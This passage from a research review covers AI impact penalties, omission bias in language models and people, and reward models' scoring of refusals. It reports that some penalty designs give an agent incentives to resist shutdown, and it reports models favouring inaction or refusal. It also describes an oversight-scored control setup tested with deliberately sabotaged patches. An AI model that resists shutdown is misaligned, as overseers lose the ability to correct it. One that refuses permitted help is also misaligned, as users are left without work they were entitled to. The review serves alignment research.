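Closing the door is a form of offsetting, since the agent undoes its own earlier action. Putting a rescued vase back on the belt is also offsetting, and the stepwise baseline was designed to prevent it. Lindner and colleagues distinguish the two by their relation to the task. Closing the door is desirable because the agent opened it only to reach the store, while putting the vase back is undesirable because the agent took it off the belt to save it. The inaction baseline encourages both kinds of offsetting, and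 the stepwise baseline encourages neither.

Krakovna and colleagues propose keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding every state in which the task is complete. In the vase example, with a penalty of 0.5 per step, the agent would receive the reward of 1 at each of the ten steps on which the vase is safe. Leaving the vase safe would then score 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5, while putting it back on the belt after one step would score 0.5. They argue that designers cannot list everything an agent should avoid but can reasonably be expected to describe a finished task.

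Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to outweigh harmful side effects of the finished state. Second, many tasks have no finished state, and the agent earns reward as it works. Third, an agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off. In the vase example, it would lose 3 of its 5 points if it were shut down after four steps.

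Other proposals try to separate the two kinds of offsetting through the baseline:

- Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. A rescued vase then becomes part of the baseline, while an open door does not, because the agent earns nothing until it reaches the store. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real completion.
- Naiff and Goel discuss comparing a whole plan with doing nothing over a limited period. A robot fetching groceries would then have a reason to close the door behind it, but the penalty would miss any harm that came after the period ended.
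- Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph to identify the consequences of reaching the goal. The agent could undo anything except those. They leave open how to extend this to tasks without a distinct goal.

All of these proposals deal with the agent's own effects. None gives an agent credit for preventing a harm that began elsewhere.

### The future-task method

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues introduced a method based on the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else. An agent that has smashed a vase, for example, cannot later put flowers in it. The method therefore adds a reward for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. Each task is to reach a particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal.

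A reward for this ability alone would lead the agent to take the customer's sushi. The method therefore adds an imaginary reference agent that has followed the default policy, such as doing nothing, since the beginning. Both agents then head for the goal of the future task, and whichever arrives first waits for the other. The value of task i is

$$V_i(s, s') = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}\big]$$

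where N is the number of steps to the goal from the agent's state s or the reference state s′, and γ is a discount factor. With γ at 0.99, a task that takes the agent five steps and the reference agent three is worth 0.99⁵, or 0.951. If the agent needs only one step, the task is worth 0.99³, or 0.970, exactly as if it had needed three. The agent can lose by falling behind the reference agent but cannot gain by getting ahead.

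This gives the agent a reason to close the door. If it leaves the door open, it can no longer do any task that requires an intact vase, while the reference agent, still in the house, can. Rescuing a vase from the belt earns nothing, because the vase has broken in the reference world and tasks that need it intact are worth zero whatever the agent does. The paper notes that in deterministic worlds the incentives are the same as for relative reachability that counts only losses, so the rescue even leaves the agent slightly worse off.

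The researchers tested the method in gridworlds. In one, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. In another, the agent has to move a box and can push it irretrievably into a corner. In two more, the agent collects coins among boxes that can get stuck. The researchers compared the method with no additional reward and with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. The figures are average side effects per episode, and both versions of the future-task method include the baseline.

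| Additional reward | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the starting state | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Whenever the task itself requires an irreversible step, the agent loses the reward for being able to return regardless of what else it does, so it has no reason to avoid further damage. The exact future-task method avoids this problem but requires too much computation in the largest world, and the approximation makes more mistakes as the worlds grow. None of the tests included the open door or a stepwise penalty, so only the worked example supports the claimed advantage over stepwise methods.

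### Sensitive environments and the need for values

In a chaotic environment, small actions have large and unpredictable consequences. Naiff and Goel observe that lifting a finger can affect the weather, delay a conception and change who is born. Lindner and colleagues argue that in such an environment almost any action, including simply moving, receives a large penalty. The agent therefore does nothing unless the penalty's weight, λ, is small, but a small λ may fail to prevent serious harm. A designer who lowers λ in fixed steps could go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe. The problem grows as agents get better at predicting consequences, because they foresee more of the differences their actions make.

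One response is to describe the world in less detail, as a sales forecaster might ignore individual customers. However, a less detailed description can still include differences in the weather. Lindner and colleagues also discuss Armstrong and Levinstein's suggestion to compare probabilities, averaging over disturbances the agent did not cause, but knew of no implementation.

Averaging has its own drawback, as an example from a 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues shows. A person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The researchers want the agent not to interfere in those 10% of cases and not to break the vase in the other 90%. That requires knowing what this particular person was going to do, which is difficult outside a simulation. The intended behaviour also includes letting the accident happen.

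Even perfect predictions would not show the agent which effects are bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it produces. It might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Changing the penalty weight λ does not help, because a high value stops production and a low one still permits the toxic reaction. Designers could express their values through the auxiliary goals of attainable utility preservation, but they would then face the original problem of specifying those values correctly.

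Commenters on Vika's post disagreed about how much of this information a penalty needs. Armstrong argued that it has to distinguish a pedestrian dying from a pigeon flying away. Vika replied that measures based on options already do, since the death removes more options. But the size of a change does not show whether it is good, so a measure that also counts gains penalizes saving the pedestrian more than startling the pigeon. Turner accepted that measures based on options miss some harms, such as a vase breaking on the other side of the planet, and Vika agreed that impact measures probably need at least some of this information.

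### Calibrated conservatism

The system that Overman and Bayati built around overseers' scores adjusts λ while the agent is at work. A primary agent gives each possible action a score U, and the system chooses the action with the highest U − λΔ_oversight, where Δ_oversight is the overseers' penalty for departing from the default. After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and sets the next weight:

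$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here α is the violation rate the operator will accept and η is the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.095 and a safe action lowers it by 0.005, so one violation in every 20 actions leaves λ unchanged on net.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first T actions is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar{\lambda} - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}$$

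where λ₀ is the initial weight and λ̄ is a weight at which the system always chooses the default. If λ̄ is 0.8 above λ₀, the bound in the same example is 14% after 100 actions and 5.09% after 10,000. It holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

The proof assumes that the default action has zero loss in every situation. If the default is to do nothing or defer, a failure to act therefore cannot count as a violation. Counting harmful deferrals as losses would not work either, because the system would raise λ after each one and become more likely to defer again. The paper lists the need for a safe default among its limitations.

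In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 software issues. The most minimal patch was the default, and the most thorough had a 50% chance of containing a deliberately inserted vulnerability. Ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated each patch after seeing four random files from the project. Another experiment used a text adventure, *Hero of Kendrickstone*, in which the default was the option with the fewest ethical violations.

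| Target violation rate | Patches with a vulnerability | Issues solved | Violations in the game | Reward in the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% | 0% | 35.0 |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 15% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates stay close to their targets. But at the 5% target the system solved about half as many issues as it did without a penalty, and an unsolved issue does not count as a loss. In a simpler version of the coding experiment, also with a 5% target, the system deferred on 66.5% of issues, although only about 30% had a sabotaged patch and two clean patches were always available. In the game, the loss counts only violations beyond the minimum available, so the agent is not penalized for violations it could not avoid. The 13 categories of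 violation range from killing to vandalism, and none covers failing to help.

Doing nothing could count as harm in only one of the experiments, a gridworld in which an agent crosses land inhabited by animals. The default action was to stay put, but harm was the number of animals in the agent's cell after each step, whether or not it had moved. When there were many animals, an agent with a fixed weight λ waited for up to 24 steps at a time and caused 88 units of harm, while the calibrated agent waited for up to 14 steps and caused 61. Overman and Bayati attribute the difference to the fixed weight being wrong for the conditions.

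### What the remaining penalties are for

Whether an impact penalty discourages protection depends on the baseline, whether gains count as impact, and who created the danger. The comparison of designs below excludes any task reward.

| Design | Effect on the score of saving the vase on the belt | Effect on the score of closing the door |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state baseline | Raises it | Raises it |
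| Inaction baseline, losses only, including future tasks | None, or a slight reduction | Raises it |
| Inaction baseline, either direction | Lowers it at every later step | Raises it |
| Stepwise baseline, losses only | None, or a slight reduction | None, or a slight reduction |
| Stepwise baseline, either direction | Lowers it once | Lowers it once |
| Calibrated oversight | Lowers it if overseers rate the rescue differently from the default | Lowers it if overseers rate closing differently from the default |

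Turner and colleagues defend counting gains as impact because it makes an agent accept shutdown and correction. In the comments on Vika's post, Turner adds that impact measures are meant both to stop advanced AI from seeking catastrophic amounts of power and to prevent ordinary side effects such as broken vases. Turner thinks the second aim is hopeless without the first, at least for a superhuman agent. On that view, some missed rescues are acceptable. Another commenter, Adam Shimi, proposed comparing outcomes with the current state, so that killing a pedestrian would count as a larger impact than braking. Turner liked the idea but warned that it gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown, since being switched off is a large change from the present.

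Vika's defence rests on responsibility. If someone dies while an agent does nothing, the death is no more part of the agent's impact than if the agent had never been deployed. This is reasonable for the vase on the belt, but it doesn't fit an agent that is already driving the car.

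## Paired dilemmas: do language models prefer inaction whatever the outcome?

Developers usually build both reward models and language-model judges from general language models. Both may therefore inherit a preference for inaction and score interventions lower, even if nobody wrote such a rule into the rubric or the training data. Researchers test for this preference with moral dilemmas, using a method psychologists developed to study people.

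### Omission bias in people

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 20 people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but might kill some children. Subjects marked the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Someone who cares only about the child's chance of survival should accept any rate up to 9 in 10,000. The average limit was about 5.5 in 10,000, and was similar when subjects decided whether to support a vaccination law.

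In another version, the vaccine had no side effects but sometimes failed, so some vaccinated children still died of flu. The average limit for a parent's decision rose to about 7.1. A given death rate means the same risk to the child in both versions, so the difference comes from whether the vaccine kills the child or fails to protect it. Missing information made people more cautious. The limit fell to about 4.4 when subjects learned that some children were susceptible to the side effects but no test could identify them, although the overall risk was unchanged.

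*Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) used a simpler choice. A disease has a 20% chance of killing, and a treatment cures it but has a 15% chance of killing. In 13% of cases, subjects refused the treatment and said they did not want to be responsible for causing deaths. When the probabilities were reversed, subjects chose the treatment in only 2% of cases. Other subjects judged people who had already acted or failed to act, which is closer to what a scorer does. They often rated harmful omissions as less immoral than harmful acts, even when the intentions and consequences were the same. These ratings were associated with the belief that omissions do not cause outcomes. *Omission bias*, a preregistered replication with 313 participants, reproduced one of the experiments.

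Researchers partly disagree about whether these preferences are mistakes. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb questioned whether the vaccination studies show an omission bias at all. Ritov and Baron themselves think the distinction between acts and omissions is usually sensible, because people who cause harm by acting more often intend it. They call it a bias only when knowledge and intention are the same for the act and the omission. They also note that people in positions of responsibility can show the opposite bias.

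Baron and Ritov, in *Reference points and omission bias*, found that people always judged an act more harshly than an omission when both led to the worse outcome. When both led to the better outcome, the difference shrank or reversed. A scorer that had learned human judgements might therefore give full credit to a rescue described as successful, but score a failed rescue lower than a failure to try.

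### Reversing the default

A single dilemma cannot reveal a preference for inaction, because someone who declines to act may prefer the outcome of inaction or dislike change. To separate these motives, Ritov and Baron's *Status-quo and omission biases* used scenarios in which things would change unless somebody acted, and subjects still preferred inaction.

The paired-frame test applies this idea to language models. In the injured-deer example from Lee and colleagues, the model decides in one conversation whether to have the waiting friend put the deer down, and in a separate one whether to stop the friend from doing so. The possible outcomes are the same in both, but the friend puts the deer down after a "no" only in the second.

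| Friend is waiting for permission | Friend is about to proceed | What happens to the deer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Suffers in the first version, dies quickly in the second | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Dies quickly in the first version, suffers in the second | Action bias |
| Yes | No | Dies quickly in both | Consistent |
| No | Yes | Suffers in both | Consistent |

A model that answers "no" in both versions brings about the better outcome in one and the worse outcome in the other, so the test does not require anyone to decide whether the deer should die.

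The omission bias rate is the share of pairs in which a model answers no to both dilemmas, and the action bias rate is the share in which it answers yes to both. A model that flipped a coin for every answer would have a rate of 25% on each, so the omission bias rate suggests a preference for inaction only if it is higher than the action bias rate.

Even an excess could reflect either a preference for inaction or a tendency to write the word "no" whatever the question, because "no" means inaction in both versions. Separating the two requires questions where "yes" means inaction, such as "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help your roommate?"

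### Chat models and people compared

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared language models with people in both respects. In their first study, they gave 22 scenarios to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Thirteen scenarios were moral dilemmas, such as whether to permit an assisted suicide or expose unethical practices. The other nine involved a choice between self-interest and the good of a group.

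In the dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not the action would break a moral rule (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). An aversion to rule-breaking therefore does not explain this difference.

Outcomes still influenced the models' choices. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, in questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. If the two kinds of question count equally, the models chose the altruistic option and the passive option about 75% of the time each, so altruism and inaction influenced their choices about equally.

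A second study, with 474 people, repeated the omission result and found a separate bias towards answering "no". The two biases can favour opposite choices, since someone who answers "no" to staying in the meeting has chosen to get up and help. The third study, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. Cheung and colleagues asked about a behaviour and then about its opposite. People's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the two wordings, while 404 Media gives a range of 9.8% to 33.7% for the four models.

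The fourth study investigated the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the version tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes-no biases. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably arise when developers fine-tune models for chat.

This matters for reward models because developers use them in that tuning. Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of individual responses are not enough to detect such biases. An annotator who compares two answers to the same question may find "don't intervene" sensible each time, and will not notice that the model gives the same advice when the default is reversed. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and chat tuning usually has several stages, so these results do not show that a reward model caused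 the bias. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) also attributes cognitive biases in general mainly to pretraining, with fine-tuning modifying them.

### The OMIT benchmark

Thirteen dilemmas are too few for precise estimates about individual models. Lee and colleagues therefore built OMIT, a benchmark of 218 paired scenarios, from an existing collection of ambiguous moral choices. They had GPT-5 rewrite each choice as a pair and told it not to give the person to be stopped any authority over the decision-maker, because a "no" might then reflect obedience rather than a preference for inaction.

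The table gives the rates for the eight models in the main experiment and then for five that the researchers added in an appendix.

| Model | "No" to both (omission bias) | "Yes" to both (action bias) | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.550 | 0.009 | 0.440 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.298 | 0.046 | 0.656 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.491 | 0.050 | 0.459 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.110 | 0.046 | 0.844 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.274 | 0.084 | 0.642 |
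| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.165 | 0.014 | 0.821 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.450 | 0.023 | 0.528 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.063 | 0.227 | 0.710 |
| *Added:* Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.179 | 0.005 | 0.817 |
| *Added:* DeepSeek Chat | 0.220 | 0.018 | 0.762 |
| *Added:* GPT-4o | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.853 |
| *Added:* Grok 4.3 | 0.119 | 0.147 | 0.734 |
| *Added:* GLM-4.6 | 0.252 | 0.023 | 0.725 |

Ten of the thirteen models answered "no" to both versions more often than "yes" to both. Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 answered "yes" to both more often, Gemini by a wide margin. In each of the three model families with two sizes (the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters), the larger model had the lower omission rate. Three pairs are too few to establish a general pattern, and the larger models may also have been trained differently.

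These rates overstate how often the bias would appear in ordinary dilemmas, because the researchers chose contested scenarios. They had GPT-4.1 mini answer 657 pairs as each of five moral philosophers, including a utilitarian and a Kantian. They kept a pair only if at least one philosopher consistently favoured one outcome and at least one other consistently favoured the opposite. The eight models' average omission rate was about 0.30 on the 218 pairs that passed, but about 0.17 on a random sample drawn from all 657. For the five added models, the figures were 0.166 and 0.075.

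The eight main models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the five added models are not the newest either. OMIT has no human participants, so it cannot show whether any of these models is more biased than people.

Another limitation is that the reversal changes what the action involves. Asking a waiting friend to go ahead is a small step, but stopping a friend who has already decided means overriding them. A model that defers to the friend's decision might answer "no" to both without having a general preference for inaction.

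### Prompts that change the rate

Lee and colleagues also tested whether four prompts could reduce the bias in the original eight models. The first asked the model to think step by step before answering. The second had it state a general moral principle, without mentioning yes or no, and then apply it. The third asked for a tentative answer, the best case against that answer, and a final answer. The fourth also asked for a tentative answer, then had the model imagine the situation with the default reversed.

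| Prompt | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0.300 | 0.062 | 0.637 |
| Think step by step | 0.140 | 0.143 | 0.717 |
| State a principle first | 0.207 | 0.111 | 0.682 |
| Argue against a tentative answer | 0.404 | 0.053 | 0.543 |
| Imagine the reversed default | 0.567 | 0.013 | 0.420 |

Step-by-step reasoning more than halved the omission rate and more than doubled the action rate. This left the two rates level, so the lean towards inaction disappeared on average, but partly because one inconsistency replaced another. Reasoning did help Llama 3.1 70B in a dilemma about a doctor whose colleague illegally gives free medicine to poor patients. The model had answered "no" both to filing a report and to withdrawing one already on its way. After reasoning, it still declined to file a report but chose to withdraw the one on its way, so patients would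 keep getting the medicine in both versions.

The two prompts that asked for a tentative answer increased the preference for inaction. Lee and colleagues suggest that models first favour inaction when they are uncertain and then use the remaining steps to justify it, but they did not test this directly. The better prompts did not help every model. Stating a principle first raised the omission rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.491 to 0.896.

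These results suggest that a language-model judge's bias toward inaction may depend on whether it reasons before giving its verdict. The bias was strongest in the conditions resembling a judge that must give its verdict first, while inaction had no advantage on average in the condition resembling one that reasons first.

### Answer words, labels and newer models

Some apparent moral preferences are effects of the answer format. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an earlier study in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must either continue or swerve. The small model they tested, Llama 2 7B, seemed to favour taking action. When they renamed the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", almost all of its apparent preferences reversed, and it nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer. The problem also occurs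 outside moral questions. In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* (2025), Llama 3.1 picked the option labelled B in about 77% of cases when comparing sets of items.

The best evidence on more recent models comes from Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, who ran 1.35 million trials on ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Most of the twenty dilemmas come from the materials of Cheung and colleagues. Huang asked whether the model approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed it. The measure of bias is

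$$b = p_+ - p_-$$

where p₊ is the probability that the model backs the course when "yes" backs it, and p₋ is the probability that it does so when "no" backs it. A model with a consistent view scores 0, and one that always answers "no" scores −1.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91. Huang also varied the order of the options, and attributed −0.70 of this score to the word "no" and −0.21 to its position. When neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no", the model showed no clear preference for rejecting things. In OMIT, the same model answered "no" to both versions of about 39 scenarios and "yes" to both versions of about one. OMIT always pairs "no" with inaction, so a bias towards the word, rather than towards inaction, could account for much of that difference.

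Newer models differed in their biases. GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning off, had almost no net bias towards "yes" or "no", but with neutral labels it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42. That figure also depended on how the questions were worded. When Huang rewrote them in the style of Cheung and colleagues, it fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, with intervals that included zero. Reasoning moved Sonnet 4.5's score 0.70 closer to zero, and all of Claude Opus 5's biases were small at maximum reasoning.

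The biases were largest in dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided and disappeared where it strongly favored one option. This may help explain why OMIT's selection raises the omission rate, since models are probably also nearly undecided on dilemmas that divide philosophers.

Huang's remedy is to replace the answer format with free responses, in which models state their decision in their own words and a second model records which option they chose. The tested models committed to an option in 97.5% of responses, and recording models from two families never assigned opposite decisions to the same committed response. A paired-frame test in this form would measure omission bias better than any yes-no version.

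### From advice to scores

These experiments mostly asked models what to do, whereas a scorer rates an action already taken or proposed, and a model's choices can differ from its ratings. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models decided which of two patients should receive a kidney and rated how far one patient's harmful behaviour was to blame for the illness. Some rated that patient highly responsible and still allocated the kidney at random, usually citing fairness. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compared judgement with action in the open model OLMo-3. In scenarios selected partly by how the model behaved, about 19% of the time it took the action it had judged wrong. So a model that advises against intervening may still give a good score to an agent that intervened, or the reverse.

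Huang also collected ratings, which are closer to scoring. Each model rated how acceptable each of the two options was, on scales such as 0 to 10. Five of the dilemmas in the main analysis have both an action and an omission version, and an omission bias in the ratings should shift all five pairs in the same direction. When Huang orders the dilemmas by average rating, the omission version comes before the action version in two pairs and after it in three. This gives no sign of a general lean towards inaction, but the evidence is weak because Huang did not set out to test for omission bias and the ordering doesn't show how large the differences are.

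Ratings also depend on whether a model judges alone or in a group. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had six models rate how acceptable it is to take actions such as pushing one person to their death to save five. Copies of a model that discussed the case in pairs or threes rated such actions as more acceptable than a single copy did, and their odds of giving a higher rating were about 1.8 times as great. A panel of judges that confer could therefore be more lenient toward a harmful intervention than a single judge.

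If a yes-or-no judge is biased towards answering "no", the effect on a rescue's score depends on the wording of the rubric. The bias lowers the score if the criterion is "The agent was right to intervene" and raises it if the criterion is "The agent should have stayed out of it". A preference for inaction would lower the score under both wordings, so a developer can distinguish it from a bias towards "no" by running the judge with each.

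## Reward model ratings of refusals, partial help and moral choices

A direct test would compare a reward model's scores for pairs of replies to situations in which someone is about to come to harm, where one reply intervenes and the other lets the harm happen. A short literature search found no published study that does this, although one may exist. The scenarios in OMIT would suit such a test because they reverse the default, but Lee and colleagues recorded how language models answer them, not how reward models score the answers.

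The injured deer shows how the test could work. Suppose a reward model favours the deer's quick death by v points and favours inaction by b points. When the friend is waiting for permission, inaction prolongs the suffering, so its advantage over action is b − v. When the friend will go ahead unless someone objects, inaction brings the quick death, and its advantage is b + v. Averaging the two removes the preference about the deer:

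$$\frac{(b - v) + (b + v)}{2} = b$$

If inaction scored 0.2 higher in the first version and 1.0 higher in the second, b would be 0.6. The Bradley-Terry formula would then give inaction a 65% chance of winning a comparison in which the outcomes were equally good.

This calculation assumes that the two preferences add up and that the replies are otherwise alike, including in length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared reward model scores for long-winded and concise answers to school mathematics problems. An older model favoured the long-winded answers, while several newer models were more likely to rank a wrong answer first when the correct one was long-winded.

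The nearest existing studies score refusals, vague answers, descriptions of moral choices and single words.

### Refusals and vague help

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared users' opinions of different refusals with scores from automatic scorers. The study used ordinary questions, such as how to recover deleted messages from a phone. Each question came with a benign motive, such as recovering a relative's family photos, and a malicious one, such as exposing someone's private conversations. GPT-4o wrote five kinds of reply, from a full answer to a bare refusal. One kind, partial compliance, seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete. The 480 participants imagined having the motive they were given and rated 3,840 exchanges on seven-point scales.

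| Reply | Helpfulness | Ethical appropriateness | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −0.62 | +1.11 |
| Redirection to a safer topic | −2.79 | −1.71 | +2.27 |
| Refusal with reasons | −3.08 | −1.45 | +2.31 |
| Bare refusal | −3.68 | −2.36 | +2.85 |

The figures are point differences from a full answer. Participants preferred partial compliance to every other way of withholding a full answer, but they liked full answers best, even when their assigned motive was malicious. The survey asked them to weigh helpfulness against possible harm when they rated ethical appropriateness. Even so, the kind of reply explained about 22% of the variation in those ratings, and the motive explained 0.04%. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to which reply prevents harm.

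Zheng and colleagues then had five reward models and GPT-4o score the same kinds of reply. They used their own questions and 440 others that look harmful, with and without a motive in the prompt. Partial compliance often scored lowest of the four ways of withholding a full answer. When the motive was malicious, several scorers ranked a bare refusal first. But two reward models ranked a full answer first on the harmful-looking questions whatever the motive, so the scorers did not share a general preference for refusing.

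These results provide little evidence about protective interventions, because partial compliance is not an intervention. A reward model may give it a low score for being vague, which is reasonable when the user has a good reason to ask. A useful warning, by contrast, usually has to be specific. The paper suggests that low rewards partly explain why language models seldom use partial compliance, but it did not train any models to test this.

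Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, compared human and model judgments of 49,938 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' replies to their own prompt and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs and used a classifier to sort the replies by type. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each type won and lost. The rest were ties.

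| Reply | Users: won / lost | GPT-4o: won / lost | Llama 3 70B: won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36 / 33 | 46 / 44 | 50 / 47 |
| Answer with an ethical caution | 38 / 34 | 46 / 46 | 49 / 49 |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8 / 51 | 31 / 50 | 27 / 58 |
| Refusal on technical grounds | 16 / 46 | 27 / 59 | 24 / 66 |

Both judges penalized ethical refusals less than users did. After adjusting for length and the type of opposing reply, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. The judges did not penalize technical refusals less than users did, which suggests that the ethical reason partly offset the penalty for refusing. Pasch attributes this to the judges' own safety training, although the study did not compare judges with and without it.

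Even so, ethical refusals lost more often than they won with both judges. Answers that included an ethical caution did much better, and after the same adjustments the penalty for the caution was only 5 points with GPT-4o and 11 with Llama. These answers are closer to protective statements than refusals are, because they give the user both help and a warning. However, the different types of reply came from different prompts, and the data do not show whether a refused request was dangerous or whether a caution prevented anything. Both judges are also old by late 2026 standards.

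Many scorers read one reply at a time, so unlike a judge comparing two replies, they can't see what a refusal withheld. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, tested how such scorers treat refusals in bias audits. They asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions, in situations such as renting a room or applying for housing assistance. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused. In one dataset it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, and in the other it refused 58 and 33, respectively.

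The researchers ran seven bias scorers on all 154 refusals. A toxicity classifier flagged none, a judge built on Mistral flagged one, and a judge built on Llama flagged 17. For ten of the 17, the Llama judge described the refusal itself as the harm in its explanation. Two judges built on Gemma flagged most replies of any kind. A scorer that matches words against a list of hurtful terms flagged every refusal, but only because the list contains "can" and the software splits "can't" into two pieces.

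With the scorers that could tell replies apart, adding refusals to the audit generally made North Koreans look less badly treated, even though they were refused more often. A better judge would not solve this, because unequal treatment shows up only across many replies. These scorers measured bias and were not reward models, but reward models also score each reply separately.

### Duties and outcomes

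A reward model that favours following rules over achieving good results might give a lower reward to an intervention that breaks a rule to prevent a greater harm. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) appears at first to have found such a model. Ghazaryan and Dönmez evaluated 27 models, including some language models whose implied rewards they calculated, and studied five reward models in depth. One test was ETHICS, a collection of moral judgements in five parts. A reward model gets a pair of texts right if it gives the preferred text the higher reward, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

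| Part of ETHICS | Preferred text | Rejected text | Accuracy of the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | A trait the character shows | A trait the character does not show | 92.9–97.7% |
| Deontology (duties) | A reasonable excuse | An unreasonable excuse | 86.1–94.4% |
| Justice | A reasonable statement | An unreasonable statement | 83.5–90.5% |
| Common sense | An acceptable action | An unacceptable action | 48.3–72.1% |
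| Utilitarianism | The more pleasant situation | The less pleasant situation | 42.1–56.1% |

The models appear to judge duties well but barely distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. Ghazaryan and Dönmez attribute the low utilitarian scores to how they posed the question. Every prompt was "Is the following situation pleasant for the person?", and the reply to be scored was a description of a situation. Neither the pleasant nor the unpleasant description answers that yes-or-no question, so a reward model that scores how well a reply fits its prompt has little basis for rating the pleasant one higher.

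The researchers then changed the prompt to ask for a description of a situation a person would find pleasant. The same texts now made sense as replies, and accuracy on the standard set of questions rose to between 69.3% and 78.7%. The model with the best score on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, improved from 41.7% to 69.3%.

The common-sense part had the same problem, and about half of its pairs also joined unrelated texts. With properly matched pairs and a suitable prompt, the five models scored between 95.9% and 99.6%.

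The questions also cannot show that a reward model prefers rules to outcomes. Choosing the more pleasant of two situations does not set an outcome against a rule, as deciding whether to break a promise to save a life would. A reward model that failed these questions would be bad at recognizing pleasant situations. The duty questions are only about whether an excuse is reasonable, so a high score on them does not show a preference for rules either.

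Another test in the paper used short stories about social norms. In one story, someone is late for work and can't find their toothbrush. In one version they buy a new one, and a colleague compliments their teeth. In the other they use their partner's, and the partner ends the relationship. The five models rated the version that follows the norm higher in 88.0% to 95.1% of pairs. But following the norm also leads to the better outcome in this story, so a model could choose correctly based on either the norm or the outcome. A test of protective interventions would need some stories in which breaking the norm prevents a harm and others in which it does not.

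*CORDA* (2026), a benchmark of moral reasoning in language models, includes dilemmas in which minimizing total harm requires causing some harm directly. When not told which moral principle to prioritize, nine of ten models behaved most like someone who puts avoiding direct personal harm above reducing total harm. Models often ignored instructions to minimize total harm when that meant harming someone directly, especially in medical scenarios. The paper suggests that models learned during safety training which outputs get low rewards, and that this training outweighs the instructions. If so, reward models would be a source of this reluctance to cause direct harm. But the paper infers this from the models' behaviour, which other parts of training could also produce.

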